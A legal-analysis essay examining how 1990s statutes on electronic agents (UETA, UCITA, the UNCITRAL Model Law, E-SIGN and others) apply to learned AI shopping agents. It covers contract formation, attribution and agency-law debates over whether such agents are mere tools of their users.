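# How well 1990s laws on electronic agents anticipated autonomous AI

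## Contract law and automated trade before the statutes

In the commercial statutes of the late 1990s, an electronic agent is a computer program or other automated means that starts or responds to transactions without review by an individual. Legislators wrote rules for these agents because businesses had begun to let computers place and accept orders, and nobody was certain that the resulting contracts would be enforceable. The main American text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 (UETA), a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted. The United Nations, Canada, the European Union and the US Congress have produced counterparts.

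Those rules remain in force, and people now delegate purchases to AI systems that learn their behaviour through training and choose their own steps towards a goal. How a 1999 statute applies to such a system depends a good deal on ordinary contract law, which the statutes left mostly unchanged.

### The contract rules underneath

A contract usually begins with an offer, a proposal definite enough that the other side can form the contract by agreeing to it. Acceptance is that agreement, given in words or by conduct, as when a commuter puts down the money for a newspaper and takes a copy without speaking.

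Courts apply an objective test of assent, although lawyers often call an agreement a "meeting of the minds". In the English case *Smith v Hughes* (1871), Justice Blackburn said that if a man behaves so that a reasonable person would believe he was agreeing, and the other party contracts on that belief, the man is bound by the contract whatever he privately intended.

Attribution means treating a record or an action as the act of a particular person. On paper, a signature normally links the document to that person, and if the supposed signer denies signing, the other side brings evidence. When an order arrives by computer, a court may have to work out whose machine sent it and whether that person should be held responsible for the order.

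In agency law, one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal). A purchasing manager who signs within her authority commits her employer, and she owes the employer loyalty. If she exceeds her authority, she may be personally liable to the seller. An "electronic agent" has no such legal relationship with its user and cannot be sued. Kerr (1999), in *Spirits in the Material World*, a study that the Uniform Law Conference of Canada helped to fund, pointed out that software agents are not agents in this legal sense because they are not legal persons.

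The law of mistake governs when a party who erred may escape the bargain, and it is fairly strict. Under general American contract law, someone who alone made the mistake must show that it went to a basic assumption of the deal, that it mattered to the exchange, and that the risk of it was not theirs to carry. Even then they need something more: that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcement would be unconscionable. A seller who types $10 for $1,000 has a good case against a buyer who spotted the slip and a weaker one against a buyer who had no reason to. (Some of the statutes added a separate right to undo slips made while dealing with a machine.)

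### The automated trade that the drafters knew

Large companies traded by electronic data interchange, or EDI, well before the web. In EDI, two firms agree on a fixed format for purchase orders, invoices and similar documents, and their computers exchange the messages directly. When a retailer's stock falls below a set level, its system sends an order, and the supplier's system checks the order against a price list and confirms. No employee has to read either message. The legal risk was modest because the firms typically first signed an ordinary contract, called an interchange agreement, that settled what the messages would mean. The UN Economic Commission for Europe published a model interchange agreement in 1995.

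Web shops sold to customers without a prior agreement. A customer who had never dealt with the seller filled in a form, pressed a button and got an automatic confirmation. Winn and Pullen (1999), in *Despatches from the Front*, wrote that lawyers had argued over many of the issues for years or even decades, and that the move to the Internet suddenly made the arguments seem new and urgent.

Universities and companies were also researching "intelligent agents," which Kerr surveyed at length. BargainFinder, from Andersen Consulting, took the title of a CD and compared prices across merchants' sites. AuctionBot, at the University of Michigan, let people write their own bidding programs and leave them to compete in auctions that could last for days. At the MIT Media Lab, a program called Maxim learned to sort email by tracking how its user dealt with messages, and made suggestions once its predictions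 were accurate enough. The learning software in Kerr's survey mostly filtered mail and news or recommended records, while the bargaining program he describes in most detail followed fixed rules.

That program was Kasbah, also from MIT, an online marketplace in which buying and selling programs negotiated for their owners. The buyer set a desired price, a maximum price and a deadline, and picked one of three strategies: anxious, cool-headed or frugal. The strategies raised the bid over time along a linear, quadratic or exponential curve. The selling program could answer only yes or no. In the original experiment, the owners received a pager message when their programs struck a deal, and then had to complete it in person.

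Suppose a buyer wants a used camera within ten days, starts bidding at $50 and will pay up to $100. A simple version of the rule sets the bid on day *t* at 50 + 50(*t*/10)^*k*, with *k* = 1 for the anxious strategy and *k* = 2 for the cool-headed one. On day five the anxious program bids $75 and the cool-headed one bids $62.50. Anyone who knows the settings can work out every bid beforehand. This is a preset program, meaning software that acts only on conditions a programmer fixed in advance.

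A buyer could instead give the same errand to a learned agent, stating the goal and the $100 limit in a sentence. The agent might search sites the buyer has never heard of, choose a $95 camera with a guarantee over a $70 one, and offer to waive the right of return if the seller adds a spare battery. Nobody wrote a rule about batteries or waiving the right of return, and the buyer could have forbidden either only by thinking of it beforehand.

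Even the programs that people imagined for the future in the 1990s tended to resemble Kasbah. Kerr reproduces a scenario from the technical literature in which a program arranges a woman's Friday evenings. It picks a romantic comedy at random, skipping those it has already chosen, orders a medium pepperoni pizza for 6:45, and charges both to her Visa card. The program moves around a network and spends her money unsupervised, but she could have written out each step herself.

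### The worry about intention

When two computers make a deal, no human intends that contract at the moment it is formed, so it might fail under the traditional view of agreement. Allen and Widdison (1996) considered possible solutions in *Can Computers Make Contracts?*, including treating the computer as a legal person and treating it as a mere machine. Radin (2000) argued more broadly that contracts in electronic commerce do not fit the usual picture of autonomous consent, since one side of the exchange is an interface.

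If courts care only about outward appearances, as the objective test holds, it should not matter that no thought lay behind the computer's message. Kerr accepted this for machines that merely carry their owner's terms. The owner of a vending machine does not know about each sale, but he chose the chocolate and the price, and the machine can alter neither. He has made a standing offer, and the contract is formed *through* the machine.

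Kerr thought the position changed once contracts were generated *by* the machine. He argued that when a program makes an offer its user neither knew of nor predicted, the user has done nothing that a reasonable person would take as assent to those terms. The program may appear to assent, but it is not a person and cannot bind itself. He also expected the difficulty to grow, writing that neural networks learn in ways that take the software beyond its original parameters and make its decisions hard to reconstruct.

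A decent reply is that the conduct that matters may be the user's earlier decision to put the program to work, knowing that it would deal with strangers. Gabriel (2000), writing as a member of the UETA drafting committee in *The New United States Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, reported that the act rests on the idea that the intention needed for a contract comes from the use and programming of the machine. That seems enough to show that the user meant to trade, but it is less clear that it shows agreement to a particular term. In the camera example, the buyer plainly agreed to spend up to $100, but it is harder to say whether she agreed to give up her right of return.

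### How courts managed without a statute

Judges had been dealing with automated transactions since at least the 1950s, and they did not treat the machine as an obstacle to enforcing a contract. In *Colonial Life and Accident Insurance Company v. Wilson* (1957), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit heard a case against an insurer that collected premiums using IBM punch-card equipment. The insurer told customers in printed notices that signing and returning twelve post-dated checks would keep a policy in force for another year, and that they should ignore reminders if they had already mailed the checks. There was evidence that George Wilson had signed and mailed his, but the insurer had no record of receiving them, and its procedure made no allowance for lost mail. When Wilson died, it refused to pay. The court held the company to its printed assurances, and Judge Brown wrote that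 if the system carried risks, "it is the Insurer's system to alter".

The Court of Appeal decided the best-known English case, *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking Ltd*, in December 1970, though lawyers usually cite its 1971 report. Francis Thornton drove up to a new automatic car park, where a light turned from red to green and a machine issued a ticket. He drove in, and was severely injured in an accident when he came back for his car. The company relied on a condition that excluded liability for injury to customers. The ticket mentioned "conditions", and the full text hung on a pillar inside.

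Lord Denning applied offer and acceptance to the machine. The proprietor makes the offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, on the terms of any notice at or near it. The customer accepts by putting in the coin or, in this case, by driving to the point where the light changed. Denning remarked that a customer may swear at the machine, but "it will remain unmoved", so terms on a ticket that emerges afterwards come too late. Only Denning adopted this analysis, though textbooks often present it as the rule in *Thornton*. Lord Justice Megaw and Sir Gordon Willmer did not decide exactly when the contract was made. All three judges found against the company because it had not given fair notice of so unusual a condition.

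In Denning's analysis, the human intention lies in the notice that the proprietor put up beforehand. This works well for a car park, where the machine cannot change the tariff, but it would need some extension to cover a machine that wrote its own notices.

The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit came nearer to the problem of a computer that does something its owner did not want when it decided *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972). Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a premium and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the check without mentioning the accident or the time of payment. Over the next few days, an adjuster, a claims superintendent and the division that handled policies all learned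 that coverage was in question. The computer did not have this information, and it issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on 4 October, about 45 minutes before the accident. State Farm waited more than a month to object.

State Farm argued that it had never chosen to cover the accident and that its computer had unavoidably produced the notice. The court disagreed. Judge Murrah wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." State Farm conceded that the payment would never have been entered into the computer if its agent had reported the accident, so the notice was avoidable. Under Kansas law, a party waives a right by intentionally giving it up with full knowledge of the facts, and State Farm's staff collectively knew the facts before the notice went out.

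The holding is narrower than that sentence suggests, and does not bind a business to whatever its computer does. It depends on identifiable errors by employees, on what the company already knew, and on the law of waiver. It also assumes that a computer acts only on the information and directions its human programmers supply, which was true of a billing system in 1969. With a learned agent, a court could still identify the people who chose the training and the deployment, but it might not find a human error that produced a particular term.

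### The instruments of 1996 to 2000

The courts had coped, but their cases involved someone who had plainly made a promise or a mistake. Businesses wanted certainty before a dispute arose, and older statutes that required "writing" and "signature" put many electronic deals at risk. State legislatures had also begun to adopt different rules. According to Gabriel, forty of the fifty states had some form of digital signature law by the time work on UETA began.

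Two kinds of template addressed this: model laws and uniform acts. An international body offers a model law to countries in the hope that their legislatures will enact something close to it. A uniform act serves the same purpose within a federation. In the United States, a body of state-appointed commissioners, founded in 1892, drafts each uniform act and debates it at two or more annual meetings before recommending it. Neither kind of template has legal force until a legislature enacts it. American uniform acts also come with official comments, in which the drafters explain the text. Courts may consult these comments, but they are not part of the enacted rule.

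The main instruments appeared within four years:

- **December 1996:** the UN General Assembly approved the *Model Law on Electronic Commerce*, the work of its trade law commission, UNCITRAL. The resolution called for a text acceptable to states with different legal, social and economic systems. Over 100 jurisdictions have since adopted it, by the count in Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, an article in a Canadian legal magazine.
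- **July 1999:** the American commissioners, meeting in Denver, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) and recommended it to all the states. By December 2000 twenty-three had enacted it.
- **July 1999:** the same meeting approved the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), on software licences and similar deals, over opposition from consumer groups, the entertainment industry and parts of the software industry. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it.
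- **1999:** the Uniform Law Conference of Canada completed the Uniform Electronic Commerce Act, which every Canadian jurisdiction except Quebec went on to adopt.
- **June 2000:** the European Union adopted its Directive on electronic commerce.
- **June 2000:** the US Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN). States could displace part of it by enacting the official text of UETA, though *UETA Project* (2000), a report prepared for New Jersey, found room for some consistent amendments.

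The UETA committee was instructed to support transactions using "existing and future electronic or computerized technologies". It chose to change the law as little as possible and to make its rules technology-neutral, defining them by function or effect so that they did not depend on one technique. Winn and Pullen describe the outcome as a procedural "overlay" on existing law. Gabriel recalls that the drafters found very few places where the existing rules were inadequate.

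### Four tests of anticipation

The word "future" in those instructions raises the question of how far the drafters succeeded, but success could mean several things. A committee can foresee a technology and still write a clause that fails to cover it, or it can write a clause so broad that it covers a technology none of its members imagined. Four tests distinguish these possibilities.

1. **Did the drafters foresee the technology?** The evidence lies in comments, drafts and the literature of the time. Kerr's article proves that a lawyer in 1999 could describe software that learns and becomes hard to explain. It does not prove that the American drafters had such software in view, since they finished their text in the same year.
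2. **Does the text cover it?** This depends on the definitions, whatever anyone had in mind. A definition that turns on the absence of human review may take in a learned agent as easily as a stock-ordering program.
3. **Does it give a defensible answer?** A rule can apply to a case and still produce a result that few people would want, such as holding a buyer to a term that nobody in her position could have expected, or releasing her from every purchase she comes to regret.
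4. **Did it leave the right things open?** A short statute passes many questions to judges and to the general law. That is sensible where the general law has a workable answer, or where a rule written early would probably have been wrong. It is harder to defend where the older law assumes a human decision behind each term and the statute offers nothing in its place.

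## How the statutes defined electronic agents and whose acts they were

UETA deals with electronic agents mainly in four short provisions: two definitions, a rule on whose acts the agents perform and a rule on how they can form contracts. Section 10 also lets an individual undo some errors made in dealing with another person's electronic agent. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted the act and published official comments with it. Some ideas that lawyers associate with the act, such as that an electronic agent is only a tool of its user, appear in the comments but not in the enacted text. The comments also contain the drafters' only discussion of machines that learn.

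### The definitions

Section 2(6) defines an electronic agent as "a computer program or an electronic or other automated ..." used independently to start an action, or to respond to electronic records or performances, "without review or action by an individual".

Section 2(3) defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions for bringing about a certain result in an information processing system. The statute probably covers a trained neural network, although a lawyer could argue that the network is not a computer program because its behaviour depends mostly on numbers that nobody wrote as instructions. Ordinary software runs those numbers, and "other automated means" would cover the system even if "computer program" did not. The drafters also asked courts to read "electronic" broadly as technologies develop, and they had in mind even biological and chemical methods of storing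 data.

The word "used" implies a user, and the act has no category for a program that trades on its own behalf. Its definition of a person covers individuals, companies, public bodies and other legal or commercial entities, and a transaction requires at least two persons. If a retailer's purchasing program negotiates with the same retailer's warehouse program, their exchange is not a transaction under the act.

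Section 2(2) defines an automated transaction as a wholly or partly electronic one in which no individual checks, "in the ordinary course", what one or both parties do or send. The quoted phrase refers to a business's usual practice, so a seller whose staff look at one order in a thousand, or step in when a card payment fails, presumably still runs automated transactions.

The National Conference gave two examples. In the first, a customer orders books through the website of Bookseller.com, whose machine takes and confirms the order. The customer is a person, but nobody at Bookseller reviews the order, and the definition requires only one side to be unreviewed. In the second, Automaker and its supplier trade by EDI. When Automaker's computer receives information within pre-programmed parameters (say, that brake pads are running low), it sends an order. The supplier's computer confirms the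 order and processes the shipment because the order falls within its own parameters. If an employee of the supplier reviews and accepts orders instead, only Automaker's side is automated, but the transaction still falls within the definition.

Both examples involve preset programs. The drafters' account of Automaker uses the phrase "pre-programmed parameters" twice, but neither definition includes it. The enacted test is whether a person reviewed what the machine did, regardless of how the machine arrived at it. On the text alone, an AI agent that picks a camera by weighing reviews against price seems clearly to be an electronic agent, for the same reason that a stock-ordering program is one.

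An AI shopping assistant that fills a basket and waits for its user to press "pay" is a mixed case. It searches and haggles without review, but a person acts before the purchase goes through. Whether the assistant counts as an electronic agent may matter little, because the purchase would usually still be an automated transaction, since the shop's side ran without a person, and the user's click would commit her in the ordinary way.

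The act's limited scope could affect AI agents. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances. It also does not apply to most of the Uniform Commercial Code, the main American commercial statute. UETA covers sales and leases of goods but not the check and funds-transfer systems, so when an agent buys a camera and pays by bank transfer, different bodies of law govern the purchase and the payment.

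### Attribution under section 9

Section 9(a) makes an electronic record or signature attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". A party may prove this in any manner, for instance by showing that a security procedure worked. The rule gives no guidance on the main question for electronic agents, which is when a program's output counts as its user's act. The drafters answered that question in comment 1, where they wrote that a person's actions include those of her human agents and those of her electronic agent, "i.e., the tool, of the person". They wanted to prevent anyone from attributing a record to the machine itself.

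The comment gives three examples of electronic records that are attributable to a person, as they would be on paper: she types her name on an emailed purchase order; her employee types it "pursuant to authority"; or her computer, programmed to order goods when it receives inventory information within particular parameters, issues an order that includes her name.

The employee in this comment has authority and the computer keeps to its parameters. The drafters did not discuss an employee who exceeds her authority or a computer that orders something its parameters don't cover. Under established agency law, an employer can be liable for the employee's unauthorized act if the employer's own conduct made her appear to have authority. The equivalent rule for a program is less clear. An agent trained by machine learning may have no parameters to exceed except a price limit and whatever its user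 happened to mention.

Gabriel's account of the rule avoids this difficulty. Under it, a court need only ask whether a person's acts were causally connected to the creation or transmission of the record, and intention is irrelevant. On that reading, a learned agent poses no special problem. The camera buyer of the previous section switched the agent on and gave it a task, and without those acts the message waiving her right of return would not exist.

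This reading is generous, but attributing a record to someone settles little about its legal effect. Under section 9(b), that effect depends on the context and surrounding circumstances, including any agreement between the parties, and otherwise on the general law. A court could therefore attribute the waiver to the buyer and still hold that, under contract law, it did not bind her.

The drafters expected most disputes about attribution to be about identity. They mentioned numerical codes, PINs and encryption keys as useful evidence, and observed that a business might need proof of its security procedure to answer a claim that a hacker had intervened. Such evidence would help much less where everyone accepts whose agent it was and the complaint is about what the agent agreed to, because even a perfect security procedure can show only that the order came from the buyer's system, not whether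 she would have wanted it.

### Forming contracts under section 14

Section 14 has three rules for automated transactions, and states have had little reason to alter them. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, which was law in March 2026, reproduces the uniform wording almost exactly.

Under the first rule, the parties' electronic agents may form a contract by interacting, even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions "or the resulting terms and agreements". The word "may" allows for the usual reasons an apparent agreement fails. At Automaker, nobody reads a particular order, but somebody has already decided what an order can contain. The statutory wording does not require this, so it would also cover a term that nobody had decided on or imagined.

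Section 14 partly resolves Kerr's objection that a user does not assent to an offer she neither knew of nor predicted. Under this section, her ignorance of a term cannot by itself prevent a contract from forming. The term may still not be part of the contract, because the third rule leaves the terms to "the substantive law applicable to it". In the camera example, the first rule means that the buyer cannot escape the contract merely because no human took part in the deal, but whether she gave up her right of return depends on ordinary contract law.

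The second rule covers a person dealing with a machine. One way the two can form a contract is for the person to do something she is free to refuse to do, when she knows or has reason to know that it will cause the electronic agent to complete the transaction. The National Conference gave the example of a visitor to a website whose opening screen warns that the information there is proprietary and for personal use only. She clicks "agree", downloads the information and then uses it for something other than personal use. The drafters thought that the click should bind her. They distinguished her from a visitor who gets in without identifying herself or indicating agreement to anything, and who may have no legal relationship with the owner.

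The test works well for a button, since people know what clicking one does. But suppose a seller's AI agent negotiates by chat, a customer writes, "That sounds about right, send me the details," and the agent ships a sofa. She was free not to write the sentence, but it is much less clear that she had reason to know it would complete the purchase. A court might well find for her, but it would have to judge from the whole conversation, much as it would with a human salesman.

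### The drafters on machines that learn

In comment 5 to section 2, the drafters described the electronic agent as a machine with "a tool function". They wrote that the person who employs a tool is generally responsible for its results, since the tool "has no independent volition of its own". But they noted that this tool is unusual because, once activated, it can initiate actions and respond within the parameters of its programming without further attention.

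The drafters explained that the act assumes an electronic agent can perform only "within the technical strictures of its preset programming". But they thought it conceivable that, during the useful life of the act, agents would appear that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically". They quoted Allen and Widdison's 1996 article on the prospect that computers would "learn through experience", modify their own instructions and devise new ones. If that happened, they wrote, courts "may construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly" to recognise the new capabilities.

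The American drafters did foresee agents that learn, at least as a possibility, and discussed them in a paragraph. The agents they described differ a little from current systems. A developer usually trains an AI model before releasing it, and the model's parameters normally stay fixed while it shops for someone. It can still write a plan or a piece of code and then carry it out, which is close to devising new instructions. It would be fairly odd to exclude such a system because it had not rewritten its own program.

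The purpose of the invitation to the courts is less clear. On a modest reading, the drafters feared that someone would argue that "electronic agent" covered only preset programs, and wanted to prevent that. Courts would then apply the rules on attribution and formation, unchanged, to agents whose behavior is learned. The problem with this reading is that the definition contains neither "preset" nor "tool", so it had no wording that a court would need to interpret broadly.

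On a more ambitious reading, courts might treat an autonomous machine as something other than a tool, and perhaps limit the user's responsibility for it. The reference to recognising "new capabilities" gives this some support. But the drafters spoke only of construing the *definition*, and they said in the same comment that the operative provisions, such as section 14, determine the effect on the user. The modest reading therefore seems better, although it makes the invitation to courts largely unnecessary.

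The comment to section 14 of the same act rejects the claim that a contract fails if no human intends it when it is formed, on the grounds that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". The comment does not mention autonomous machines.

Automaker both programmed and uses its system. Its staff chose the parameters, so their intention fixes the content of each order, and by putting the system to work they showed that they meant to be committed. A consumer who gives an AI agent an errand has used it, but a developer she has never met trained it. The drafters were inconsistent about which of these people counted. The comment to section 9 mentions "the person operating or programing the machine", while the prefatory note to the act describes machines "programmed and used by people" and concludes that the machines' actions would bind the *user*.

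The answer in the prefatory note is probably right for a contract, because the seller is dealing with the buyer and has no reason to look for a contract with whoever trained the buyer's software. But it means the intention has to come from use alone. The user of a packaged ordering program in 1999 had not written the code either, but she would normally have entered the quantities and prices, while the user of a learned agent may have entered only one sentence.

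Comment 5 also weakens one of the two reasons the drafters gave for holding the user responsible. The first reason was that a tool has no volition of its own, and a machine that acts autonomously puts that reason in doubt. Autonomy matters much less to the second reason, that the user decided to put the machine to work, since she made that decision whichever kind of program she chose. The drafters had no need to choose between the reasons for Automaker, because both lead to the same result there, but they can lead to different results for the autonomous machines the drafters went on to imagine.

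The prefatory note also states flatly that a machine's actions "will bind the user", but no section of the act contains that rule. Under the enacted text, a contract *may* be formed through electronic agents, and a record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The act has no special defence for cases where an agent malfunctions or behaves unpredictably. The drafters left an agent's own errors mainly to the general law of mistake.

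### The neighbouring instruments

Other legislators also addressed formation and attribution, but their wording varied more than their common purpose would suggest. The table includes the later United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts, which the General Assembly adopted in 2005. It covers international dealings between businesses and excludes purchases for personal or household use. It uses "automated message system" instead of "electronic agent", which at least avoids suggesting legal agency.

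| Instrument | Formation by machine | Whose act it is |
|---|---|---|
| UNCITRAL Model Law on Electronic Commerce (1996) | Article 11: data messages can express offer and acceptance, and their use alone does not invalidate a contract | Article 13: a message counts as the originator's if it came from a system that the originator, or someone on its behalf, programmed to operate automatically; other presumptions protect the recipient |
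| UETA (1999) | Section 14: electronic agents may form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the terms | Section 9: the record must be the act of the person; the comments treat the agent as that person's tool |
| UCITA (1999) | Section 206: electronic agents may form a contract, but a court may grant relief for fraud, electronic mistake or the like | Sections 107(d) and 214: the agent's operations bind the person using it, and its acts count as that person's |
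| Uniform Electronic Commerce Act, Canada (1999) | Section 21: two electronic agents, or an agent and a natural person, may form a contract | No attribution rule |
| E-SIGN (2000) | Section 101(h): an electronic agent's involvement is not by itself a reason to deny a contract effect | Section 101(h) applies only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound |
| UN convention (2005) | Article 12: the lack of human review of each action is not by itself a reason to deny a contract effect | No attribution rule |

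Of these texts, only the Model Law of 1996 makes programming part of its enacted test of attribution. That test suits a preset program better than a learned agent. It is a strained description of a general-purpose AI agent used by millions of people to say that the developer programmed it on the user's behalf. UNCITRAL was broader in its guide for legislatures, which says that automatic messages "originate" from the legal entity *on behalf of which the computer is operated*. UNCITRAL also warned against reading the law as making a computer the subject of rights and obligations, and left questions of agency to other rules.

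Under section 101(h) of E-SIGN, a contract is not void merely because an electronic agent made it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person to be bound. This condition gives the user some protection, but Congress did not define the phrase, so a court has to look to other law before it can apply the section. In a state that has adopted UETA, the court would presumably find most of the answer in section 9 of that act and its comments. New York never adopted UETA, so a court there would have to rely more heavily on the state's ordinary contract and agency law. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a law firm's commentary, treats both E-SIGN and UETA as part of the existing legal framework for purchases by AI tools.

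Congress took its definition of an electronic agent from UETA, but specified that the agent acts without human review "at the time of the action or response". The Canadian drafters used a similar phrase. *ESIGN & the UETA* (Whitaker, 2001), a lawyer's comparison of the two acts, classed the difference as not material. But the added words settle a small doubt about learned agents. A user may approve a shopping plan on Monday or read a log of purchases on Friday, but an agent that buys a camera on Wednesday still acts without review at the time.

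Canada's act and the UN convention leave attribution entirely to the general law. This avoids fixing a theory about tools or programming in legislation, but neither text helps a court that accepts a contract as valid in principle and is unsure whose contract it is. UNCITRAL returned to attribution in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a European Parliament and Council Directive*, submitted in December 1998, was the first version of the Directive on electronic commerce. Winn and Pullen reported that Article 9, as the Commission then conceived it, would have barred member states from preventing the use of systems such as "intelligent electronic agents" for contracting. The final directive does not mention such agents, and its Article 9 requires member states to ensure that their law allows contracts by electronic means.

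The omission mattered little, because the Commission's remark was about obstruction, and a state can allow a contracting method without deciding who is responsible for the results. But the remark shows that by the end of 1998 the Commission, like the American drafting committees, was aware of the idea of "intelligent" software making contracts.

### The presumptions that the drafters dropped

The Americans also considered a much stronger kind of attribution rule. Article 13 of the Model Law is based on an UNCITRAL rule on payment orders, and it protects the person who receives a message and has to act on it. If the recipient properly applies an authentication procedure that the supposed sender had agreed to, it may treat the message as genuine. UNCITRAL explained that this protection lasts until the supposed sender gives notice that it did not send the message, or the recipient knew or should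 have known that. Notice releases the supposed sender only from then on, so a supplier that has already acted on the order keeps its protection.

Early drafts of UETA likewise contained presumptions that attached legal consequences to the more secure technologies. According to Winn and Pullen, the committee removed them because they did not suit a procedural statute, and some observers at its meetings objected strongly. Winn and Pullen cite the clause validating contracts between electronic agents as one of the removed provisions, but the official text kept it as section 14.

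UCITA's drafters kept presumptions longer. Kaner's *E-Commerce Provisions in the UCITA and UETA*, written shortly before the July 1999 vote, describes how the February draft would treat the victim of a theft. A digital signature depends on a secret key stored on the signer's computer. Suppose a repair technician copies the disk, takes the key and signs purchase orders in the owner's name. If the owner already used digital signatures with the seller, the draft attributed the orders to her once the agreed procedure identified her as the signer. She could avoid responsibility only by proving that the culprit had not gained access through her staff, her equipment or a source she controlled, so she would lose if the crime went unsolved.

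Kaner criticized UCITA and wrote for customers' advocates, but the draft did contain the feature he described. UCITA's drafters dropped it just before they finished. Section 214 of the version the commissioners approved attributes an electronic event to a person if it was the act of that person or her electronic agent, or if agency law or other law binds her to it. The party relying on the attribution has to prove it.

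The change matters more now than it did then, because an AI agent generally works with its user's passwords, saved cards and accounts. If the presumptions had survived, a seller might have needed to show little more than that the credentials were valid. Under UETA and the final UCITA, valid credentials are evidence, and the user can respond that an intruder was in control. She has a weaker defense if her own agent behaved strangely, because UCITA attributes the agent's acts to her and the comments to UETA support much the same result.

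### UCITA's strict rule and its failure

UCITA has the clearest rule on whether the user is bound. A person who uses an electronic agent is bound by the contracts it makes, even if nobody was aware of its operations or reviewed the results. The rule does not depend on finding the user's intention in the programming. Suppose the camera buyer's agent also gets a licence for photo-editing software and accepts a clause that lets the publisher reuse her pictures. Under UCITA, the starting point is that she is bound.

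A court could still grant the buyer relief for fraud or electronic mistake under section 206, and it could refuse to enforce a term that was unconscionable or violated a fundamental public policy. Combining a firm rule for ordinary cases with stated exceptions for bad ones is fairly sensible, and both the rule and the exceptions are more explicit than in UETA. However, an agent that works exactly as designed and accepts a poor term might not have made an "electronic mistake", and the buyer would then have to show that the term was unconscionable or against public policy.

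Few courts have had to resolve this, because only Virginia and Maryland enacted UCITA. UCITA began as a proposed Article 2B of the Uniform Commercial Code and needed the approval of the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that shares responsibility for the code. According to Winn and Pullen, that approval came to look unlikely, and in April 1999 the commissioners announced that they would turn the draft into a freestanding act. In May, the institute's three members on the drafting committee declined to continue.

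The finished UCITA had 108 sections, compared with 21 in UETA, and ran to more than 300 pages with its notes. Opponents feared it would apply even in states that rejected it, because a software publisher could choose Virginia law in its standard contract. Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont later passed laws to protect their residents from such clauses. The commissioners stopped promoting UCITA in 2003.

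The act's opponents, including librarians, objected to it on grounds other than its rule on electronic agents, mostly licence terms and its reach into copyright. Kaner raised seven issues with the two drafts, including stolen signatures, customers' mistakes, legal notices that nobody reads, and the seller's power to choose the law and the court, but none was about binding a user to the operations of her own program. The rule on electronic agents failed along with the rest of the statute and survives in two states, where it applies mainly to software and digital information.

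## The view that the rule for tools already covers learned agents

UCITA's rule that a program's operations bind its user is in force in only two states, but several scholars think general law has much the same effect without it. They regard a learned agent as a tool and hold that people are responsible for the tools they use. If they are right, the legislators of the 1990s anticipated AI rather well, because their rules work the same way whether or not a machine learns.

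The argument has four steps:

1. UETA's definition of an electronic agent turns on the absence of human review, so it covers learned agents.
2. A person who puts a tool to work takes its results.
3. How the tool arrived at a result is legally irrelevant.
4. A learned agent therefore binds its user to the contracts it makes, as a vending machine binds its owner.

Kerr would have accepted the conclusion only for vending machines, because their owners choose the product and the price. The tool argument doesn't require the user to choose the terms, only to put the machine to work. But the general rule about tools appears in UETA's official comments, not in its enacted text, so anyone relying on it needs support from the common law.

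### Programs as instrumentalities

That support comes mainly from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). A Restatement is the American Law Institute's summary of the common law on a subject, which judges often follow but do not have to. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* quotes the key passage, under which a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Only a person can be either, and for this purpose a person must be able to hold rights and owe duties. This includes corporations but excludes programs, however capable they are.

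The Restatement puts animals in the same category. Its Reporter, or drafter, the Duke law professor Deborah DeMott, cited a case that classed dogs as instrumentalities when a robber used them as a dangerous weapon. She also quoted a philosopher who credits animals with purposes and desires. The comparison with animals supports the tool argument because a dog learns from experience and does things nobody taught it, yet the law does not treat it as a person.

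An argument from legal capacity is also stronger than the UETA drafters' point about volition, because it would still hold if a machine acquired something like a will. But dogs do not negotiate contracts, so the comparison with them shows only that a learned agent is not its user's legal agent. It does not show that the user must honour every bargain the agent makes.

DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (about 2006) went further towards that conclusion. She compared an electronic agent to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. If the program malfunctions, "even in ways its designer or user did not anticipate", agency law protects the user no more than it protects the owner of a faulty fax machine. She also rejected a comparison with an employee on a "frolic", the legal term for leaving the job to pursue one's own ends. An employer may escape liability for an injury that an employee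 causes on a frolic, but the user of a malfunctioning program has no such excuse.

The fax machine is a good comparison for an agent's legal status but a weaker one for its behaviour. A faulty fax machine tends to garble a message that somebody wrote. When the camera buyer's agent waives her right of return, the message is clear, and the seller has no particular reason to suspect that she never considered waiving it.

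Powell argued that the Restatement was already behind the technology. It seemed to cover only automated programs, which work in structured settings and adapt little to the unexpected, while autonomous systems can respond to events that nobody anticipated. Powell wanted the law to recognise such systems as persons and thought the Restatement left room for this, because it describes programs as instrumentalities only "at present". UETA's comments contain a similar reservation about machines that might one day act autonomously.

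DeMott has since returned to the question in *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*, posted in May 2026, which describes agentic AI as a tool that can complete tasks without continuous supervision. Mik (2026) reviews the article in *A Warning on Agentic AI* and quotes her conclusion that agentic AI is "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". It is not the common law agent of either, since software cannot consent to that relationship or take on its duties.

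Twenty years of technical progress therefore did not change DeMott's classification. She also warned that borrowing selectively from agency law could detach its terms from the doctrines that give them meaning. Fully recognizing software as a legal agent would have side effects too. For example, the law would treat the user as knowing material facts that her software has processed.

### Why the user takes the results

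Classifying a learned agent as a tool rules out one basis for holding the user liable. Binding her to the contract requires a further reason, and the best one concerns the other party.

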